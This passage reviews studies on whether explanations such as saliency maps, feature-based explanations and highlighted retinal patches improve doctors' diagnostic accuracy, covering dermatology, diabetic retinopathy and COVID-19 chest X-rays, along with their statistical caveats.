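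The most encouraging result for saliency maps among experts comes from a very small study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025). Furby, Cunnington and colleagues asked 12 people with dermatology expertise to diagnose ten skin images each. All of them saw the model's diagnosis and its estimates of visible features, such as scaling, and could adjust those estimates. Half also saw saliency maps. Accuracy was 81.7 percent with the maps and 75.0 percent without them, a difference of four diagnoses out of the 60 in each group.

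The one-tailed p-value was 0.09, which would be about 0.18 in a test that allowed for harm as well as benefit. The maps didn't significantly change how often the experts agreed with the model, so if the gain was real, it came from better judgement about when to follow the model rather than from following it more often. Because both groups had the feature estimates, the study doesn't show what maps would add to a prediction alone.

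Clearer gains have come from explanations that use doctors' own criteria. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on explanations that dermatologists had written and marked on images, so that it names the features that suggest melanoma and shows where they are. The average accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9 percent with predictions alone and 82.7 percent with explanations (P = 0.013). This measure weights melanomas and harmless moles equally. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. They had seen the same 16 images in the earlier part of the study, so a second look may explain some of the gain.

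In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) took a different approach to early diabetic retinopathy. Their network scores small patches of the retina separately and averages the scores to reach its prediction, so the highlighted patches are part of the calculation, whereas Integrated Gradients produces its map afterwards. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, saw up to 12 boxes around the patches with the strongest evidence of disease. The researchers report that this support improved accuracy on mild disease by 17.5 percent and made screening about 25 percent faster. Such boxes may suit mild retinopathy especially well, because its signs are tiny and a doctor who knows where to look can check each one.

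Results from a working hospital are less encouraging. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 45 emergency physicians received a model's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps while interpreting chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They received the predictions and heatmaps together, so the study can't separate their effects. It does show that help which improves answers in an experiment may not affect doctors who are treating patients and have other information to rely on.
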